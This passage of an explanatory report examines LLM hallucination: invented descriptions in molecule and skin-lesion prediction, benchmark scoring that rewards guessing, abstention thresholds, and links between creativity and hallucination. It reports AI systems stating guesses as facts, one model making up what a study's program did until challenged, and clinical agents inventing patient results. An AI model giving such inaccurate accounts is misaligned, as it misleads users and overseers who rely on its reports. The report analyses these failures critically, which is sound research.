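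Hard subjects could explain some of this pattern, since a model that knows little about a subject will make several errors in a row. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at responses that contained both kinds of claim. The larger models were still more accurate overall. On one set of questions, 37% of the smallest model's claims were supported, compared with 75% of the largest model's.

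Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to catch errors, but it can also lead the model to build on them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2% to 11% on average. It also examined 240 responses in which two open models supported a false claim. In 82% of them, the model introduced a small error while gathering evidence and carried it through to a confident conclusion. Something similar might explain why o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate on BBBP when given hallucinated descriptions, though nobody has tested this.

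Newer models can still build on details they made up. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts a session in which Claude Fable 5 reported a study's numbers accurately but made up what one of its programs did. The model also wrote a ranked list of objections that reviewers might raise, based on a study design it had not checked. It admitted this when challenged. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such errors occur.

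The closest parallel to the description experiments comes from systems that act as a doctor and question a simulated patient. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, a system called OpenManus invented patient statements or test results in 97% of 214 cases. A filter caught 532 of the 728 inventions. The rest affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases, though an affected diagnosis isn't necessarily wrong. A version with medical tools and other changes reduced this to 36.0%.

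### Questions of fact and rankings

A false premise can by itself determine the answer to a factual question. If a prompt wrongly states that a patient is allergic to penicillin, a model that relies on this will reject penicillin even when it is the right treatment. In the molecule experiments, the description only shifts a molecule's score, and the ranking changes only if the shift is large enough to move one molecule past another.

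However, ROC-AUC can hide serious damage to a single case. Suppose a false description lowers an active molecule's score in the HIV test, and 100 inactive molecules overtake it, moving it from 20th place to 120th. Only 100 of the test's 175 × 3,938 = 689,150 pairs of active and inactive molecules change order, so the ROC-AUC falls by less than 0.02 points. But a chemist who could test only the top 41 molecules would now miss this one.

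False text can also ruin a whole ranking if it consistently concerns the property in question, as the reversed tags did in Park and colleagues' experiment.

### An average gain can hide harm

Suppose descriptions correct 12 answers in every 100 and make 5 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 7 points, but whether this is an improvement depends on which answers changed. If the 12 corrected answers were false alarms about harmless moles and the 5 new errors are missed melanomas, the descriptions do more harm than good whenever a missed melanoma is more than 2.4 times (12/5) as bad as a false alarm.

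Something like this happened in one part of the medical test by Zhou and colleagues. On a set of expert-level questions, the models received a true statement supporting the right option and false statements supporting all the others. Average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3%, but the models lost 25.5% of the answers they had got right before. For every 100 questions, they corrected roughly 20 answers and changed roughly 12 from right to wrong. The true statement probably explains most of the corrections.

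Even meaningless text can both help and hurt. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four tests and asked each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one point on every test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy rose by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But on the 10% of GPQA questions where the added text hurt Gemini most, its accuracy fell by 21.5 points, after adjusting for chance variation.

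It was hard to predict which questions a model would answer less accurately. The changes in one model's accuracy on each question had almost no correlation with the changes in another's. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. A developer therefore can't assume that a description will do harm only in cases that look difficult.

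He and colleagues report GPT-4o's net gain on skin lesions, but not how many of its right answers became wrong when it was given the hallucinated captions. If the captions produced the gain by making GPT-4o more likely to answer "benign", they could also have made it miss many more melanomas. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, at the threshold that gives GPT-4o its best accuracy on Sattler and colleagues' images, it would miss about 158 of 500 melanomas, up from 16. There is no evidence that the captions had such an effect, but the net gain does not rule it out.

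### When invented text becomes data

HyDE discards its invented passages after the search, but a saved description can do damage later, when readers no longer know where it came from. If a chemical database stored the false description "naphthalene core" with a molecule, a chemist searching for naphthalene compounds would find that molecule and might draw wrong conclusions about it.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they put two blog posts and two research papers about it online, with obvious jokes such as thanks to a colleague at the Starship Enterprise. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the condition as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers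 also cited the papers as genuine in a medical journal article that was later retracted.

In biology, the invented material may be numbers, which are harder to recognise as false. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) asks how scientists who measure genes and proteins on a large scale can use generated data without letting an unnoticed hallucination become a false discovery. The main distinction is between a hypothesis and evidence. If a model wrongly picks out a molecule as promising, the mistake wastes time and money, but a laboratory test will expose it. If the model wrongly rejects a molecule, nobody may ever test it. Using descriptions to choose which molecules to test carries both risks, but doesn't by itself put a false result into the scientific record.

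Generated data is more dangerous when it replaces measurements, though Burger thinks it can still be fairly safe as a comparison group. Suppose scientists count a gene as linked to a disease only if it differs more between patients and healthy people than 95% of genes differ between two healthy groups. If hallucinations make the generated healthy groups more varied, that threshold rises, so scientists will overlook real effects instead of finding false ones. This holds only if the errors are unbiased. If the generator consistently made a gene look less active in healthy people than it is, patients with normal activity in that gene would seem to have an abnormality.

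In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) quotes Burger's concern that a model may distort real measurements at some stage of a long analysis, where researchers would struggle to notice it. Burger also accepts that a hallucination could lead to a real discovery, as laboratory accidents sometimes have, if scientists verify it in the usual way. *From descriptive to generative*, a review of methods that map gene activity within tissue, also calls for independent validation before anyone treats a generated signal as a biological finding.

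Hallucinated data doesn't always make predictions worse. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* examined artificial patient records based on 12 large datasets. Hallucinations were often very common, but in most cases having more of them did not make prediction programs trained on the records less accurate. Where accuracy did fall, the drop was negligible. A program that learns from thousands of records may still pick up the right overall patterns when many individual records are wrong, but a doctor who relied on one of those records would not be protected from its errors.

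## Should models be trained to stop hallucinating if hallucinations can help?

Models should be trained to stop hallucinating in the sense that matters to users, which is presenting guesses as facts. A developer can do this and still let the model guess when someone asks. Some ways of reducing hallucination make a model's writing less varied, but others make it more varied. The molecule and image experiments used only descriptions written as fact, so it is unclear whether descriptions labelled as guesses would help a predictor as much.

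### Readers cannot see which statements are guesses

People mostly ask a model about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing false answers. Hu and colleagues point out that errors are hard to detect when a model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise. An error can do more harm when the model acts on it, for instance by carrying out a transaction.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't fit the letters, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none was "I don't know". Someone who saw all three would realise that at least two were invented, but most users see only one.

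### Why pretraining produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. A language model can do the easier task by labelling a statement "valid" whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. The test for this task mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. The two error rates are then related by

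rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate at recognising valid statements) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it can do no better than a coin toss at recognising it, an error rate of 50%. The formula then gives 2 × 50% − 1/364 − δ, which is almost 100% if δ is close to zero, so a well-calibrated model that names a date will nearly always be wrong.

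A related result predicts how common such errors are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The rule doesn't explain every hallucination. Models often invent academic references, even though most real ones appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

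A model can avoid making false statements if its calibration error, δ, is large. For example, a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be badly calibrated because the training text contains many real answers. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so later training has to teach a model to abstain.

### Why later training doesn't remove the guesses

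Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know." A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, however small its chance of being right. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares models to students facing hard exam questions. The researchers reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little.

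Developers use scores like these to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive affects what they release. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Human ratings can also encourage hallucination. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The model can then earn a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for saying "I don't know".

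Kalai and colleagues measured how much a model's score on an ordinary test drops when it abstains if unsure. They had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The percentages below are new calculations from the published scores.

| Model | Right → right with the check | Wrong → wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
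| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also some right ones, so all four models would rank lower with it on a leaderboard that counted only right answers.

The researchers' remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when

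p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. When the prompt stated this rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models had to answer every question and used the check to choose the better of their two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

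### Abstaining on cue

A model might follow such a rule by judging how sure it is, or it might just react to the word "abstain". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to distinguish the two using 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

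The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. One version of a model made inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

Moon also made the task easier by telling the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

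The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the failure may be specific to small models. Still, a developer can't conclude from a high abstention rate that a model has learned to recognise its guesses. Alternatively, a separate program can apply the threshold. It asks the model how likely its answer is to be true, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if the corrected estimate meets the threshold. Moon found that this worked well at a threshold of 50% when the correction came from the same kinds of question. At 75%, a correction based on one set of questions worked poorly on another.

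### Is elimination possible?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a way for people to rate a model's reliability, cites a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs.

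The disagreement is largely about definitions. The proof counts any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" can be one. OpenAI's argument concerns only false answers, which a model can avoid by declining to answer.

Abstaining works only if the model can detect that its answer may be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes evidence that larger models are reasonably good at judging their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, some errors don't come from missing knowledge. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday problems like the one about walking to a car wash, in which an obvious answer conflicts with a practical requirement. The error rate was 3.6% for the Gemini model, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Rewarding a model for abstaining may not help with these errors,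 because a model that overlooks the requirement has little basis to rate its answer as uncertain.

### The argument from creativity

The best-known argument for tolerating hallucination concerns new ideas, not classification. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first papers to make it. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) summarise its view as being that hallucination may be a source of novelty as well as a factual error. They also cite a 2024 paper by Peiqi Sui and colleagues, who found that hallucinated text can be more coherent and more like a story than other output. These qualities improve a narrative, but they could make a false statement in a medical answer more convincing.

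*Position: Reframing Hallucination* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, goes further. It argues that penalising every departure from known facts suppresses the random exploration that innovation needs, and it distinguishes hallucinations that are noise from those that are new and valuable. But a chemist who receives ten strange claims about a molecule has to test them to find out which one is a discovery. Until someone has run those tests, training can't reward that claim and penalise the other nine.

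In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) proposes checking hallucinated ideas with abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, and with explicit constraints that an invention has to satisfy. His system identified hallucinations better, repaired faulty explanations and produced more feasible inventions. Galitsky concludes that developers should govern hallucinations instead of eliminating them. But in his system too, an idea becomes useful only after something other than the generator has tested or repaired it.

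### Does less hallucination mean less creativity?

If hallucination and creativity were the same ability, every method that reduced one should reduce the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected roughly this result and tested three methods:

- Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model write a draft, think of questions that would check it, answer them and revise the draft.
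- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how the model chooses each word. It subtracts an early layer's predictions from those of a later layer. This favours words that become more likely as processing continues.
- Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

One test used 199 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and forbade up to five techniques. The originality score was the share of techniques in the model's program that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The other test had models revise stories to meet 7 to 39 requirements. Its variety score was based on how rarely a story repeated sequences of two, three or four words. The table shows the change relative to the same model without any of the three methods.

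| Method | Originality of programs | Variety of stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

CoVe mostly increased originality and variety, DoLa slightly reduced them, and RAG made little consistent difference. None of the methods much changed how often a model wrote a correct program that obeyed the restrictions. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead a model to consider more options, as questions can lead people to do. RAG may have had little effect because the contest problems read like short stories, while the documents it retrieved were tutorials and technical references.

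The main results show how much each method changed creativity, but not how much it reduced hallucination in the same programs and stories. DoLa may therefore have lowered creativity because it removed more hallucination than CoVe did. In a further experiment, Banerjee and colleagues identified the layers whose activity best predicted original programs, most of which were early layers. Strengthening those layers and weakening the least predictive ones made output more original without reducing the rate of correct solutions.

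### Shared parts inside the model

Glazer and colleagues looked for a connection inside two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model was also the predictor that gained most in the molecule study. They disabled one small part of each model at a time by replacing its output with its average value, then measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then disabled the ten parts of each model that mattered most to creativity, again one at a time, while the model answered trivia questions.

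Disabling some of these parts raised accuracy more than disabling parts chosen at random did. When asked for the opera singer born Helen Mitchell in 1861, Llama originally answered "Emma Calvé", but it correctly answered "Nellie Melba" with one part disabled.

Next, they recorded the model's internal state while it wrote unusual stories and ordinary ones. The average difference between the two gave them a "creativity direction". They could add it to the model's state to push the model towards unusual writing, or subtract it to push the model away. The table gives the results for both models. The surprise score measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence of a story to the next.

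| Push | Trivia accuracy, first and second model | Surprise score, first and second model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly away from creative writing | 54.2%, 50.0% | 0.039, 0.058 |
| None | 50.2%, 45.0% | 0.051, 0.079 |
| Strongly towards creative writing | 44.0%, 33.8% | 0.057, 0.083 |

In this experiment, suppressing hallucination also suppressed creativity, though not in proportion. The strong push towards creativity raised the two models' surprise scores by only 12% and 5%, but lowered their accuracy by 6 and 11 points. In the second model, pushing away from creativity at half strength achieved nine tenths of the full-strength gain in accuracy, and lowered the surprise score by 9% instead of 27%. The scores moved irregularly between settings, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a developer could gain some accuracy with little loss of creativity.

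Glazer and colleagues also computed a "hallucination direction" from the difference between right and wrong trivia answers. Its cosine similarity to the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They conclude that the trade-off is built into how current models work.

That conclusion is broad for a study of two fairly small models, and it depends on what counts as a hallucination. The trivia prompt required a word or phrase and gave no option to abstain, so every wrong answer counted as one. One such answer was "CIX" for 1009 in Roman numerals, which is a slip rather than an act of imagination. A model that learned to answer "I don't know" would hallucinate less without necessarily becoming worse at storytelling. Glazer and colleagues instead tested a change that affects everything the model writes.

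The measures of creativity also differ in whether they reward errors. *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) asked models questions with several correct answers and compared the output of different layers.

| Study | What counts as creative | Can failed or incoherent output score well? |
|---|---|---|
| *Shakespearean Sparks* | Variety among correct answers | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, programs | Techniques absent from human solutions | Yes, the program need not work |
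| Banerjee and colleagues, stories | Few repeated word sequences | Yes, random words would score highly |
| Glazer and colleagues, surprise score | Large changes of meaning between sentences | Yes, a story that jumps between subjects would score highly |

*Shakespearean Sparks* also reports a trade-off between creativity and hallucination, so scores that reward errors can't explain all of the evidence. But none of these tests measures whether a false statement helps with a later task, such as making a prediction about a molecule, which is a different benefit from a more varied story.

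### Asserting and supposing

When a chemist tells a colleague "this molecule contains naphthalene", the colleague may rely on it. If the chemist instead says "suppose it contains naphthalene", the colleague can work out what would follow without believing it. If the molecule contains no naphthalene, only the first statement is misleading.

The main argument for eliminating hallucinations is that they are false assertions, while the main argument for keeping them is that they can supply ideas to try out. Those ideas are just as useful when presented as suppositions, so the two aims conflict little if a model can invent when asked and otherwise avoid presenting guesses as facts.

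Results on SimpleQA offer some evidence that a model that abstains on some questions by default can still make useful guesses when told to answer. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and abstained on about 33%. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed the same, the extra guesses added about 9 right answers and 24 wrong ones per 100 questions. With that many wrong guesses, a user would want to know which answers are guesses.

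Training should discourage habitual hallucination, in which a model invents things without being asked, gives no sign of doing so and can't reliably stop. Invention on request serves a known purpose. HyDE, for example, has a model make up passages, uses them to find real documents and then discards them. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. That ranking suits a user who wants the truth, but it would be a poor way to score a model that someone has asked for ten speculative explanations.

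Training could reward both kinds of behaviour if each prompt specified which one to use. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about exams, where people guess more than they do in ordinary life. Moon's results suggest that small models, at least, may respond only crudely to such instructions, since the added line mattered much more than the stakes. Glazer and colleagues also propose separating the two modes, either by wording prompts differently or by training and designing models to keep creative and factual processing apart.

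### Would a labelled guess still help?

The distinction doesn't fully cover the experiments that started this debate. Yuan and Färber asked for descriptions, not guesses, and He and colleagues asked for ordinary captions. The outputs were hallucinations in the usual sense, and the gains came from text that looked like statements of fact.

A model that recognised its own guesses might write something else. Take the BBBP case in which the false caption described a biphenyl as naphthalene. A more careful generator could have written any of these:

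| Approach | Possible sentence |
|---|---|
| Assert the guess | "The molecule has a naphthalene core." |
| Label the guess | "The molecule may have a naphthalene core, but the two rings might not be fused." |
| Leave the guess out | "The molecule has two aromatic rings." |

If the original sentence helped by drawing attention to the rings, all three versions should help, and honesty would not reduce the benefit. If it helped because it was definite, the hedged version might do worse. The four cases that He and colleagues describe make that a real possibility.

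The label could also change how the predictor uses the text. In the medical test by Omar and colleagues, a warning made GPT-5 far less likely to adopt an invented detail. If the predictor similarly discounted a labelled description, it would lose the benefit along with the harm. A developer could leave the label out of the predictor's prompt but keep it in the system's records, so that people would still know where the text came from. But if the predictor explained its answer, it might cite the invented ring as a fact, so the explanation would need a label as well.

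An experiment could settle much of this by having the same generator describe each molecule three times: once as usual, once using only statements it is confident about, and once as a list of guesses with a probability for each. If the predictors did equally well with all three, developers could train away confident falsehoods without making the predictions worse. If the usual descriptions worked best, removing falsehoods would conflict with predicting well, but for this task only. A company could then keep a separate, non-public generator for molecules instead of tolerating false statements in an assistant that millions of people use.

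### Conditions for deliberate use

Anyone who wants to use invented text on purpose should first show that it works better than no text, accurate text of similar length and style, and irrelevant or meaningless text. The comparison needs enough cases, none of which were used to choose the generator, the prompt or the temperature. If two kinds of text led to different results in a fifth of cases, the difference in accuracy on the 205 molecules in the BBBP test would have a standard error of about 3 points. It would take about 900 molecules to put a gain of 3 points two standard errors above zero. The results should also show how many right answers of each kind became wrong.

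Hallucinated text should always carry a record of its origin, including the model and prompt that produced it, so that nobody later mistakes it for data.

Users should not see hallucinated text presented as a finding. A dermatologist could receive the predictor's answer and its measured error rate, but not a caption that mentions a blood vessel feature nobody has observed. If the dermatologist asks for reasons, the system should either show the caption labeled as a model's guess or give no explanation.

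Important results also need checking against a source other than the models involved. A chemistry program could check a molecule's structure, and a laboratory test could check its effects. Asking the same model again is a weaker check, because it may repeat its mistake. When Kalai and colleagues had models compare two of their own answers, the models still gave wrong answers to between 9% and 20% of all questions.

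Finally, the system needs a fallback, such as the faithful caption that He and colleagues suggest. A simple way to decide when to use the fallback is to run the predictor with and without the invented text and compare the answers. If the system always chose the answer without the text when the two differed, the text would never have any effect, so the system should send those cases to the independent check instead.

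This could improve accuracy more than trusting the text. In the earlier example, where descriptions correct 12 answers in every 100 and spoil 5, checking the 17 changed answers would raise accuracy by 12 points instead of 7, because the check would keep the corrections and reverse the new errors. The invented text would then only show which cases need a closer look. Irrelevant text might identify the same uncertain cases, so the initial comparison should test for that too.
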